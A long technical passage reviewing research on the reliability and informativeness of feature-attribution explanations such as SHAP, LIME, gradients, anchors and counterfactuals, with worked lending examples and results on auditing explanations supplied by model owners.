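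The problem also appears in a family of simple curves, which may look less contrived than the altered models. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse models of the form axⁿ − x. For n = 2, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. If the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of s, the attribution at x = 1 is (1 − s)a − 1. The next table shows how often the signs of the slope and the attribution disagree for four baselines when each model's a is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

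| Baseline | Mean square s | Attribution when a = 2 | Signs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single value 0 | 0 | 1 | 15% |
| Even spread, −1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 24% |
| Even spread, −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 31% |
| Even spread, −3 to 3 | 3 | −5 | 62% |

Even the 69% agreement in the third row is less useful than it looks. The attribution there is 0.25a − 1, which is negative unless a exceeds 4. That happens for about three models in 100,000. An analyst who ignored the attribution and always answered "the slope is negative" would also be right 69% of the time.

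However, an analyst who knows that the target model has the form ax² − x can do much better by using the size of the attribution as well as its sign. In the third row, the slope equals 8 times the attribution plus 7, which gives 8 × (−0.5) + 7 = 3 for the original model. The theorem does not rule this out because the family of models with this form is too narrow to include the altered models. How much an analyst can learn from an attribution therefore depends partly on what they already know about the model.

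### Trained networks

The theorem describes the worst model in a class, which may not resemble the models people get from ordinary training on ordinary data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, then checked how well the networks' behaviour near particular inputs could be inferred from each method's attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing on almost all the tasks. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data.

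These results weaken the objection, because nobody had altered the networks to mislead an explanation. But they don't show that SHAP fails on every trained model, and later work gives a condition under which an attribution does follow the slope. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, considered smooth models and a single baseline input. They proved that if an attribution is complete and linear and gives zero to features the model ignores, each feature's number equals the gradient times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. For a linear model the remainder is zero. Otherwise, on inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is at most

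L × d × M/2,

where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L is how strongly the attribution method responds to a change in the model's output.

In the quadratic example, curvature makes the attribution negative even though the slope at x = 1 is positive. The gradient times the distance from the baseline mean is 3 × 1 = 3. The curvature is 4, and the average squared distance from x = 1 to the baseline values is 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, so the remainder is −4 × 1.75/2 = −3.5. The attribution is the sum, −0.5. An analyst who knew only that the curvature was at most 4 in magnitude could calculate that the remainder lies between −3.5 and 3.5. An attribution of −0.5 is therefore too small to determine the sign of the slope, but an attribution of −4 would show that the slope is negative. With access to scores, though, it is simpler to query the model at x = 1 and x = 1.01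 and compare the outputs.

Even for a linear model, a feature's attribution can have the opposite sign from its slope. If each extra thousand of income adds 0.02 to the score and an applicant earns ten thousand less than average, the attribution for income is −0.2, but moving toward the average would raise the score. An applicant who earns more than average gets a positive attribution for income and would also score higher by earning more.

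### Directions, rankings and averages

Scientists also use attributions to predict how an output will change when an input changes. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026), a study of the atmosphere, suggests that the sign of a SHAP value may indicate how an output responds when a feature moves in a given direction. The paper multiplies each SHAP value by the sign of the feature's deviation and averages the results over the test data. For the curve 2x² − x and the baseline from −1.5 to 1.5, this average is −0.75. The average slope is −1, so the summary correctly indicates a downward overall trend, but it does not show that the slope at x = 1 is +3.

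A feature can also strongly affect the output without consistently raising or lowering it. If the output is x², large positive and large negative values of x both raise it, and ranking features by the average size of their SHAP values would put x near the top. *φ-Table* (2025) handles such cases by reporting importance and direction separately. It gives each selected feature a coefficient with an interval and reports no direction if the interval includes zero.

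Tests on a language model's internal features provide some evidence in SHAP's favour. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 sentences to compare attributions for these features with the effects of switching them off. SHAP values calculated for one sentence predicted the direction of the effect in that sentence better than values averaged over many sentences did. They also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but that advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence. Switching a feature off returns it to a reference value, which is close to the comparison SHAP is built on, so the result is less informative about small changes or changes away from the reference value.

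*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a second impossibility result, which concerns the ranking of correlated features, for which many similarly good models can exist. When two features had equal effects, their SHAP order flipped between models nearly 50% of the time, whatever the correlation between them. Taking the dependence between features into account did not help. The problem Bilodeau and colleagues identified is different because it can arise within a single model whose attributions never change.

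*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many criticisms of explanation methods, including that nobody knows what a perfect attribution looks like. It treats these criticisms mainly as guidance for research and defends using imperfect methods in practice. That defence is reasonable when an attribution is a first look at a model and nothing better is available, but it is weaker when someone wants to know how a particular change to an input would affect the output, because anyone with query access can run the model on the changed input.

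### Reasons that do not help refused applicants

Cheon and colleagues measured how often the usual explanations point to a change that would get a loan applicant approved. They trained models on three lending data sets and explained each refusal by listing the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They then tried changes to each feature, leaving out impossible ones such as becoming younger. They called a feature responsive if changing it, along with anything that necessarily changes with it, could lead to approval.

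For a logistic regression model trained on HELOC, a data set about home equity loans, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations contained no responsive features. This is partly because only 41.0% of the refused applicants had a responsive feature. Another 36.8% would have had to change two or more features together, and the remaining 22.2% could not have gotten approval through any change.

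A fairer measure is how often a method identifies a responsive feature for people who have one. The table below shows this rate, calculated from the published figures. "Boosted trees" are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Data set | Model | Refused applicants with a responsive feature | SHAP names one | LIME names one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 55% | 18% |
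| HELOC | Boosted trees | 25.3% | 70% | 27% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 0% | 11% |
| German credit | Boosted trees | 68.2% | 1% | 0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 73% | 48% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Boosted trees | 76.0% | 75% | 77% |

The German credit results are poor largely because applicants can change only 9 of the 36 features, and the methods usually list others. Restricting SHAP to the changeable features raises its success rate from 0% to 47% for the logistic model, but this may still be worse than choosing features at random. Applicants who had a responsive feature had 1.8 of them on average (counting no more than four per person), so picking four of the nine changeable features at random would have named at least one for 57% or more of these applicants. The data set has only about 229 refusals, so the gap between SHAP and random choice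 is uncertain.

On HELOC, by contrast, the restricted version of SHAP identified a responsive feature for 72% of the applicants who had one, while picking at random from the 31 changeable features would have done so for about half at most. SHAP therefore gave information about useful changes in one model and apparently none in the other, and an applicant who receives a letter cannot tell which kind of model produced it.

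The logistic models are too simple to satisfy the impossibility theorem's assumptions, so the theorem doesn't explain their failures. For these models, an attribution can point in the right direction, but even the largest possible change may be too small to reach the cut-off. Attributions also don't account for which features a person can change.

### Querying the change directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether any income in a range of width d would raise an applicant's score by at least e. The analyst also knows a Lipschitz bound L on how fast the score can change with income. The analyst then tries n random incomes in the range and answers "yes" if any of them raises the score.

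If no income in the range raises the score, the test always answers "no", so its specificity is 1. If some income raises the score by e, nearby incomes must also raise it, because the score cannot fall faster than L. It stays above its present level for a distance of at least e/L on either side, which makes a patch of width 2e/L. A random query lands in this patch with probability 2e/(Ld), and all n queries miss it with probability (1 − 2e/(Ld))ⁿ. The sensitivity is therefore at least

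1 − (1 − 2e/(Ld))ⁿ.

For example, suppose the range extends 10,000 either side of the applicant's income, so d is 20,000. If we are looking for a rise of 0.2 and the score can change by at most 0.05 per thousand, the patch is 8,000 wide and covers 0.4 of the range. Five queries find it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Adding the specificity of 1 gives a total of at least 1.92, compared with the limit of 1 for complete and linear attributions.

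The number of queries needed rises steeply when the analyst varies many features at once. With ten features and the same proportions, the patch covers 0.4 of each feature's range, or 0.4¹⁰ of the whole, about one part in 9,500. This assumes that L limits the change in score relative to the largest change in any one feature. About 20,000 queries then give a sensitivity of 88%, and 22,000 give 90%. Testing the ten features one at a time takes only about 50 queries, but would miss the combined change of income and district that the applicant in the refused district needs.

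The formula also assumes that the whole patch lies inside the tested range. If the best income is at the edge of the range, half of the patch may fall outside, and five queries have only a 67% chance of finding the rest. In the worst case for ten features, where the best combination is in a corner, reaching a sensitivity of 90% takes about 22 million queries.

If a lender returns only labels, the analyst has no Lipschitz bound to use, because a label jumps from "refuse" to "approve". The analyst can instead estimate what share of the possible changes leads to approval. Estimating this share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes at most 738 random queries, however many features there are. But the estimated share can be close to zero even when one valuable change exists. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also uses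 sampling, to certify how stable an explanation is, and its procedure works with any model and any attribution method.

Cheon and colleagues propose giving applicants a responsiveness score for each feature, which is the share of possible changes to that feature that lead to approval. They used 500 random changes per feature for data with continuous values. If at least 1% of the possible changes worked, 500 queries would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. The method needs rules about what can change, and the sampler must respect links between features. For example, an applicant who waits for a longer account history also gets older, so the analyst has to change both fields in the same query. The published scores include only rules that apply to everyone, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a particular applicant can make the change.

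Every successful query is also a counterfactual, and it may change several features. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the effect of one chosen change among the features, instead of comparing the input with a background distribution. This ties the attribution to a change that someone might make. But dividing the effect can hide that the features have to change together. For the applicant in the refused district, an equal split would credit half of the approval to a higher income and half to a new address, although neither would have any effect alone.

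Direct queries also show how far and in which direction a feature has to move, which a list of reasons does not include. In one of Cheon and colleagues' models, an applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Reducing this to 66% would have led to approval, but reducing it to 55% would not have, and approval became possible again only below 50.4%. Income was a responsive feature for another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, but the model would have approved them only if their income had fallen by at least 581.

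## When an explanation says more than the prediction itself

A refused applicant already knows the model's output for their own application. An explanation adds to this only if it narrows down how the model treats other applications. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear attributions cannot settle certain questions of that kind. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation supports any new conclusion about a model's outputs, and they answer this question for gradients, SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals.

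### What an explanation rules out

The framework starts with every function the target model could be and removes some of them in two steps.

1. The recipient begins with the model class F, which contains every function that fits what they already know about the target model f.
2. The recipient learns the output for the explained input x₀. The set P contains the functions in F that give x₀ the same output as f.
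3. The recipient learns the explanation. The set E contains the functions in P for which that explanation would also be correct.

An explanation is non-trivial if E is smaller than P, meaning that it excludes at least one function. This is a weak requirement, because a function that remains may give the same outputs as the excluded one on every input anyone will ever try. An informative explanation also excludes some pattern of predictions. To test for this, draw a random sample S of n inputs, and write P|S and E|S for the patterns of outputs that the functions in P and E can produce on S. The explanation is informative for that n if

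Pr(E|S ≠ P|S) > 0.

An explanation method is informative for a model class if this condition holds for every function in the class and practically every input, once n is large enough. The method is fully uninformative if the condition fails at every n. In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, the test was whether an explanation reduced the class's ability to fit random labels. The new test is easier to pass, so failing it is a stronger result.

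Suppose an applicant knows that a lender approves everyone whose income minus debt exceeds some cut-off, but not what the cut-off is. The applicant has a difference of 40,000 and got the loan, so the cut-off is below 40,000. The lender adds that it would have refused the same applicant at 20,000, so the cut-off is at least 20,000. This explanation is informative because it rules out approval for someone with 15,000, which the decision alone did not. But if the lender could also make exceptions for individual applicants, the explanation would not rule that out, because the person with 15,000 might be an exception.

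### Straight lines and wiggly lines

An explanation that only repeats the prediction is trivial, because every function in P passes it. It is also perfectly faithful to the model, so faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful.

The gradient of a shallow decision tree is non-trivial but uninformative. A tree's output is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero excludes trees with a cut exactly through x₀, but moving such a cut very slightly produces a tree that the explanation allows and that has the same outputs on the whole sample.

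For a linear function, the gradient determines everything. A straight line with height 5 and slope 2 at x = 3 can only be 2x − 1. (If the recipient already knew that the slope was 2, the gradient would add nothing.)

Now suppose the recipient knows only that the function stays within 0.01 of some straight line. The function 2x − 1 − 0.001 sin(4000(x − 3)) never differs from 2x − 1 by more than 0.001, but its slope at x = 3 is 2 − 4 = −2. The sine term can also fade out before the nearest input in the sample, so the outputs there match the line exactly. The slope at x₀ can therefore be positive or negative whatever the function does elsewhere, and the gradient is fully uninformative.

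### Results for gradients

The paper's main theorems follow the same pattern, in which a method is informative for a restricted class and uninformative for a richer one.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slope; polynomials of unlimited degree | Functions with limited slope and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
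| SHAP values | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor below 100% precision | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | – | Trees of unlimited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous functions |
| Any other counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a Lipschitz bound, if the recipient also gets the counterfactual's score |

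A function's gradient at x₀ is informative if its curvature is limited, but not if only its slope is, because the slope could then still change arbitrarily fast near x₀. If the slope at x₀ is s and the curvature is at most β, then moving a distance t changes the output by between st − βt²/2 and st + βt²/2. For example, the curve 2x² − x has slope 3 at x = 1 and curvature 4 everywhere. A recipient who knows both numbers can conclude that the output at x = 1.5 is between 1 and 2 higher than at x = 1 (the actual increase is 2), and that it is higher at every x between 1 and 2.5.

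Where the full gradient is uninformative, so is anything calculated from it alone, such as its sign or its largest entry.

### SHAP values and the depth of a tree

The theorem on SHAP concerns the interventional version, which breaks the dependence between features. Interventional SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If the features vary continuously, a random sample practically never contains such an input. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore have any output in a tiny box around each sample input, and restore the average by adjusting its output in another box, without changing the SHAP values at x₀.

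A limit on depth removes this freedom. Suppose a tree has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 at x₀ = 0.8 with a SHAP value of 0.4, so its average output is 0.6. If the recipient knows that the tree makes only one cut, it cannot output 0 at both 0.1 and 0.7, because the cut would have to lie between 0.7 and 0.8, and the average would be at most 0.3. A tree with three cuts can produce this pattern if it cuts at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.75 and outputs 0, 1, 0 and 1 in turn, which gives an average of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6. The deeper the tree is allowed to be, the longer a pattern must be before the average can rule it out, and with no limit on depth, no pattern is long enough.

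SHAP fails in the same way on additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, if those functions can be trees of unlimited depth. This is surprising because SHAP suits additive models best. Each feature's SHAP value is its own function's output minus that function's average. But if a function can jump anywhere, its value at one point does not determine its values elsewhere. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) makes a related complaint. Extended Shapley values can also recover models in which features interact if they include a term for every interacting combination, but with many features the result is no longer readable.

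SHAP can also be uninformative for simple functions if the data lie on a line. Suppose a form asks for annual income and monthly pay, each "high" or "low", and the two always agree. Half of the applicants are high on both and get an output of +1 (approval), and the rest are low on both and get −1. SHAP also evaluates the model on mixed forms, which no applicant submits. If the model outputs +1 for high income with low pay and −1 for the reverse, an approved applicant's income gets a SHAP value of 1 and their pay gets 0. Swapping the two mixed outputs swaps these SHAP values but changes no real decision. Günther and colleagues prove that in this setting SHAP is fully uninformative for functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, if the recipient already knows the average output. SHAP is informative for these functions when the data fill the whole grid.

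The paper has no theorem about LIME weights, but the argument about tiny boxes probably applies to them too, because LIME fits its weights to outputs across a whole neighbourhood. Tiny boxes around the sample inputs would shift the weights only slightly, and a few small corrections elsewhere could undo the shift.

### Anchors and counterfactuals

If a rule for approval has 95% precision, the 5% of applicants who satisfy it but are refused could be anywhere in the region it covers. The precision therefore doesn't establish how the classifier treats any particular applicant, though a reader may think it does. For any finite sample, a deep enough tree can refuse every sampled applicant who satisfies the rule while the rule keeps its 95% precision. The tree puts a box around each of these applicants, small enough that the boxes together cover no more than 5% of the people who satisfy the rule.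 It then refuses others who satisfy the rule until the precision is exactly 95%.

An anchor with 100% precision leaves no room for exceptions, but queries alone cannot establish one for a rich model class.

A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest shows how the classifier treats a whole region of inputs. If the nearest approved application is 8,000 away from the applicant's own, the lender refuses every application closer than that. Without this guarantee, a counterfactual reveals only the label of a single point, and a rich class contains functions that match that label and do anything else on the sample. Practical search methods use shortcuts and do not guarantee the nearest point. Finding the smallest change to any one feature guarantees refusals only for inputs that differ from the applicant's in a single feature, and a random sample practically never contains such an input.

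### Adding more explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that, with one exception, the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. Even thousands may therefore not be enough to piece together the whole model, although analysts do average SHAP values over data sets to get a global picture. A function can satisfy each gradient or counterfactual by changing only in an arbitrarily small area, so a finite number of them leaves it unconstrained on the rest of the sample. For SHAP, the inputs that share an exact feature value with any of the explained inputs still have probability zero.

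Two imperfect anchors that overlap can combine into a perfect one. Suppose the rule "income at least 60" has 90% precision for approval, and "income at least 60 and debt at least 40" has 50% precision. The lender then rejects 10% of the people who satisfy the first rule. If a fifth of those people also satisfy the second rule, and half of that fifth are rejected, they account for the full 10%. The lender therefore approves everyone with an income of at least 60 and a debt below 40.

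### Certain and probable conclusions

The negative theorems concern what a recipient can exclude with certainty, but an explanation that excludes nothing can still change the probabilities considerably. If an anchor predicts approval with 95% precision and we pick ten people at random who satisfy it, the chance that the lender refuses all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The definition still counts that pattern as possible and the anchor as uninformative. It would also count a PAC guarantee as uninformative, since a surrogate that agrees with a rich target model on 99% of inputs may still disagree on every input in a given sample. Günther and colleagues leave exclusion with high probability to future research.

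The definition can also be too broad, because an explanation counts as informative even if it only rules out a pattern in a region that contains one applicant in a billion. The paper describes informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. It does not measure the amount of information or show how to extract it.

Within these limits, the result holds even for explanations that an honest provider computes exactly, and presenting them more clearly cannot add the missing information. But it covers only tabular data, and its proofs assume that features vary continuously. Many forms record age in whole years or answers as yes or no, so applicants often share exact values, and the proof for SHAP does not carry over directly.

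Günther and colleagues also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong lead does little harm. An applicant who has only a letter usually cannot query the model to check such a lead.

### How rich a class trained models form

Every real tree has limited depth, because either the software sets a limit or the tree stops growing when it runs out of training examples to separate. The theorem shows that SHAP is informative for any limit K, even 1,000. But a tree of depth K can have 2ᴷ end points, and the proof uses a sample large enough to put an input in each one, which takes over a billion inputs when K is 30. In theory, a recipient who knows only that a tree has at most 30 levels is much better off than one who knows nothing, but this is probably not true in practice.

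The model class describes what the recipient knows about the model. If a lender's model is exactly linear but the applicant knows only that it is differentiable, its gradient is uninformative to the applicant. The abstract for an invited talk by von Luxburg, one of the paper's authors, describes most widely used explanations as informative only if the function is already simple (NeurIPS, 2026). The theorems also require the recipient to know that it is simple.

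Some trained models vary sharply enough to mislead someone who receives an explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, trained a forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth on heart disease data. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, the SHAP value for age was positive for some and negative for others, even at nearly the same age. They also trained a model of 100 boosted trees with a depth of only 3. Around one patient, its SHAP values for age rose with age, but raising that patient's age alone lowered the predicted risk. Around another patient, its SHAP values followed its predictions fairly well. These examples do not show how often each case occurs.

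### The shape of the decision boundary

*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) offers a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no test. The measure is based on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's score is exactly 0.5. Two similar patients with the same diagnosis should get similar explanations if the boundary is smooth, but can get different top features if it is jagged.

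Their method samples points on the boundary and measures the distance between them along it, which is longer than a straight line if the boundary winds. The similarity of two boundary points is exp(−λd), where d is the distance along the boundary and λ is a setting. The similarity of two inputs is an average over pairs of boundary points, with more weight on the points close to each input. A Gaussian process, which predicts a value at one input from the values at similar inputs, then estimates how uncertain each explanation is.

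Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces lowers the similarity between inputs, so an explanation at one input is weaker evidence about its neighbours. (The paper's abstract states this relationship backwards.) They then train boosted trees with increasing penalties on the number of leaves and measure the average uncertainty of SHAP explanations.

| Data set | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 |
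|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 1.573 | 1.177 | 1.158 |
| Online shoppers | 0.209 | 0.123 | 0.092 |
| German credit | 2.665 | 1.747 | 0.250 |

Penalizing large weights also cut uncertainty by two-thirds in a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, but it made little difference in a larger network trained on colour photographs. Three earlier measures, which track the noise in calculating an explanation, mostly stayed flat on the tabular data.

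Since Hill and colleagues built their measure from the shape of the boundary, these results mainly confirm that it responds to complexity. They do not test whether people draw more wrong conclusions from the explanations it marks as uncertain. The measure also assumes a particular pattern in how explanations vary along the boundary, so a low value does not guarantee that an explanation is reliable. But it can rank two explanations of a model whose complexity nobody can limit in advance, a case the theorems do not cover. Hill and colleagues also cite research that links complex boundaries to more errors on new data, which is some reason to expect accurate models to be less complex than the theorems allow.

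### Sending a guarantee with the explanation

Günther and colleagues propose that the provider send an extra statement along with the explanation. This statement can limit what the whole model could be, for example by giving the depth of a tree, or describe how stable the model or the explanation is near one input.

Suppose a lender approves scores of at least 0.5, and an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 (both in thousands) is refused with a score of 0.40. The lender supplies a counterfactual with an income of 45 and the same debt, which scores 0.62. It also guarantees a Lipschitz bound, under which the score changes by at most 0.02 per thousand of distance. The distance between two applications is √(a² + b²), where a is the difference in income and b the difference in debt. The counterfactual's score is 0.12 above the cut-off, so the lender must approve every application within

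0.12/0.02 = 6

thousand of it, as long as the other fields stay the same. If the applicant reaches an income of only 42 and their debt grows to 24, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The score is then at least 0.62 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.52, and the lender must approve. At an income of 40 and a debt of 24, the distance is 6.4 and the guarantee no longer applies, although the lender may still approve.

The applicant's score is 0.10 below the cut-off, so the bound also implies that the lender refuses every application less than 5,000 away from the applicant's own. This follows from the prediction and the bound alone. The explanation adds that applications near the counterfactual are approved, but the recipient needs the counterfactual's score as well as its label to work out how far those approvals extend. If the counterfactual scored only 0.501, approval would be guaranteed within 50 of it instead of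 6,000.

A similar guarantee works for SHAP. Suppose a model's scores lie between 0 and 1, a patient scores 0.7, and the provider guarantees that each of the five SHAP values differs by at most 0.05 between this patient and similar ones. The SHAP values add up to the score minus a constant, so the similar patients all score between 0.45 and 0.95. This narrows the range of their scores, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it does not determine their labels.

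Günther and colleagues later turned such guarantees into plain-language "explanation cards", which they suggest could also help providers meet transparency duties under the EU's AI Act. One card advises a refused loan applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but that a new job or another dependant may change the decision. Another card, for a model that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and 32 hours of work a week, and warns that the advice holds only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's, a condition few people would guess.

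The region on the card is essential because a promise that more savings will also work covers only a single line of inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that such a promise is not enough to make a counterfactual informative for continuous functions. They have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, and leave that to future user studies.

The regions on the loan and income cards come from the leaves of a single decision tree, which requires access to the model's internals. The SHAP card uses a patient's 50 nearest neighbours and shows a band for how much the prediction changes when each neighbour's age varies. If the band is wide, the doctor should not read the SHAP values as the effect of age. A band calculated from 50 patients is good evidence about similar patients, but another patient could still fall outside it.

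An analyst with only query access faces the same difficulty with a Lipschitz bound. Two applications 1,000 apart whose scores differ by 0.05 would disprove the lender's limit of 0.02. But no number of queries consistent with the limit can prove it, because the score might still jump between the points tested. The applicant therefore has a guarantee only if someone with inside access has established the bound.

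## Checking explanations supplied by the model's owner

A refused applicant usually gets an explanation from the lender. The applicant wants to know whether the decision was wrong or unlawful, while the lender would prefer a reason that nobody can dispute. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call such a situation adversarial in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In a cooperative situation, such as engineers debugging their own model, everyone wants the most revealing explanation. If providers have a reason to, they can make the explanations of a biased model look harmless.

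### The provider's choices

A lender can influence an explanation without falsifying anything, because no method gives the uniquely correct one. It can compute several explanations and send the one it likes best. Bordt and colleagues list four things the provider controls: the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data.

Their experiments show how much choice this leaves the owner. On the German credit data, which have 20 features, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression model that had reached the same decision. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.

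Having several counterfactuals is useful in a cooperative setting, because a doctor can compare them. But an applicant disputing a lender's decision sees only the one the lender picked.

A regulator could prescribe a method and its settings. Bordt and colleagues accept that simple tests can exclude methods that ignore the model, and that researchers have proposed principled settings for LIME. But they argue that many plausible options remain. Prescribing one would stop the lender from choosing a method or settings after seeing the results. The lender would still choose the model, however, which also affects the explanations.

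Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the provider's explanations. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner has to query the model, and could use the same queries to look for discrimination directly.

### What a group of applicants can check

Outsiders often cannot query the model freely. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who has only a random sample of inputs, with the model's prediction and the accompanying explanation for each. A consumer group that collects decision letters from applicants is in roughly this position.

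Here, a local explanation consists of a region around the explained input and a simple classifier g that is supposed to match the target model f inside that region. An anchor fits this description directly, because its rule defines the region and g gives the same label everywhere in it. Gradients and LIME fit less directly, as linear classifiers that are supposed to match f near the input. SHAP does not fit, because it specifies neither a region nor a classifier.

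The auditor checks whether g agrees with f on the other sampled inputs that fall in the region. The local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which g and f disagree. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ and estimates how many explanations have a local loss of γ or more.

If 2% of the people who satisfy the anchor "income at least 60 and debt at most 20" live in the refused district, the anchor has a local loss of 2% as an explanation for approval, so it passes with a tolerance of 5%. An explanation whose region contained only the applicant would have no loss, so it would also pass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore describe their check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider.

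### The size of the region

The auditor can check an explanation only against other inputs in its region, so small regions require large samples. Suppose inputs are spread evenly and each region spans a tenth of every feature's range. With two features, a region holds 0.1² of the inputs, or 1 in 100, so the auditor would need about 10,000 applicants to find 100 others in one region. With ten features, it holds 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, and the auditor would need about a trillion applicants. For a region to hold 1% of the inputs with ten features, it would have to span 63% of every feature's range, which is too wide to be considered local.

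Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove bounds in terms of λ, the smallest share of inputs that any explanation's region holds. Their auditing procedure splits the sample in two and uses one part to test the explanations given for the other. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it succeeds with a sample of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

where ε₁ is the relative error allowed in the tolerance γ, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the estimated share of bad explanations. If γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1, this comes to about a million inputs for λ = 0.01 and 100 trillion for λ = 10⁻¹⁰.

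The lower bound shows that no cleverer procedure avoids the problem. Whatever procedure the auditor uses, there is a model with anchor-like explanations on which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, if the sample is no larger than

1/(2,592 × λ^(1−8ε)),

where ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. With ε = 0.01, this is about 610,000 inputs for the ten-feature example and 970 trillion for 20 features. The two bounds are far apart for any given λ, but both grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

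The proof shows that an auditor cannot rely on combining weak evidence from many regions, because it constructs models that the auditor cannot tell apart at all until several inputs have landed in the same region. In the ten-feature example, a sample of 100,000 applicants would contain, on average, one case of an applicant who falls in another's region. A larger sample would contain many such cases, but they would not help the auditor distinguish these models unless several applicants fell in the same region.

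These are worst-case results. Real records cluster, so a region may hold far more of them than it would if they were spread evenly, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors on tables with few features. A consumer group also needs much less evidence to refute one explanation than to estimate how many are bad. If the lender says it approves everyone who meets a certain rule, one refused applicant who meets the rule is enough to refute that explanation.

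Providers cannot always avoid the problem by using larger regions. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres of nearly equal size, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider explanations that consist of a ball around the input and a straight cut through it. For a point on the outer sphere, any such explanation either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the inputs in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. This maximum is 1 in 19,683 for 10 features and about 1 in 1.2 billion for 20.

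The bounds do not apply to an auditor who can choose the inputs, because that auditor can generate as many as needed inside one region. With about 1,000 queries, the auditor can measure one explanation's local loss to within a few percentage points, if they know which inputs in the region are realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that where regions are small, only a third party with more access to the model can check the explanations.

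### How much honest explanations help

A truthful provider's explanations can save an auditor a lot of work. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who chooses the queries, knows the model class and receives a correct label and explanation for each query. The auditor wants to know whether one feature, such as the district, ever changes a decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. As with random queries for a hidden rule, this takes about ln(1/δ)/ε pairs, where ε is the share of pairs for which the feature matters and δ is the tolerated chance of missing it.

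| Explanation | Model class | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | About ln(1/δ)/ε pairs |
| Nearest counterfactual | Linear classifiers | 1 |
| Anchor | Linear classifiers | Proportional to the number of features, as without explanations |
| Path through the tree | Decision trees | Proportional to the number of nodes |

One counterfactual is enough to work out the relative weights of a linear classifier, because the shortest path to a flat boundary is at right angles to it. Suppose a model approves applicants if three times their income is at least four times their debt. For someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 50, the nearest approved application has an income of 56 and a debt of 42. The changes, +6 and −8, are in the same proportion as the model's weights, 3 and −4. Any feature that stays the same, such as age, has a weight of zero.

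This result depends on knowing that the model is linear. Our lender's model is not linear, because of the exception for one district. If an applicant from elsewhere has an income of 30 and a debt of 20, the nearest counterfactual changes only those two numbers. An auditor who wrongly assumed a linear model would conclude that the district never matters.

In the worst case, anchors don't help the auditor, because a truthful anchor may cover only inputs whose labels the auditor could already work out. With typical anchors, though, the auditor needed less than half as many queries on the census data to estimate a linear model's weights as accurately as without anchors.

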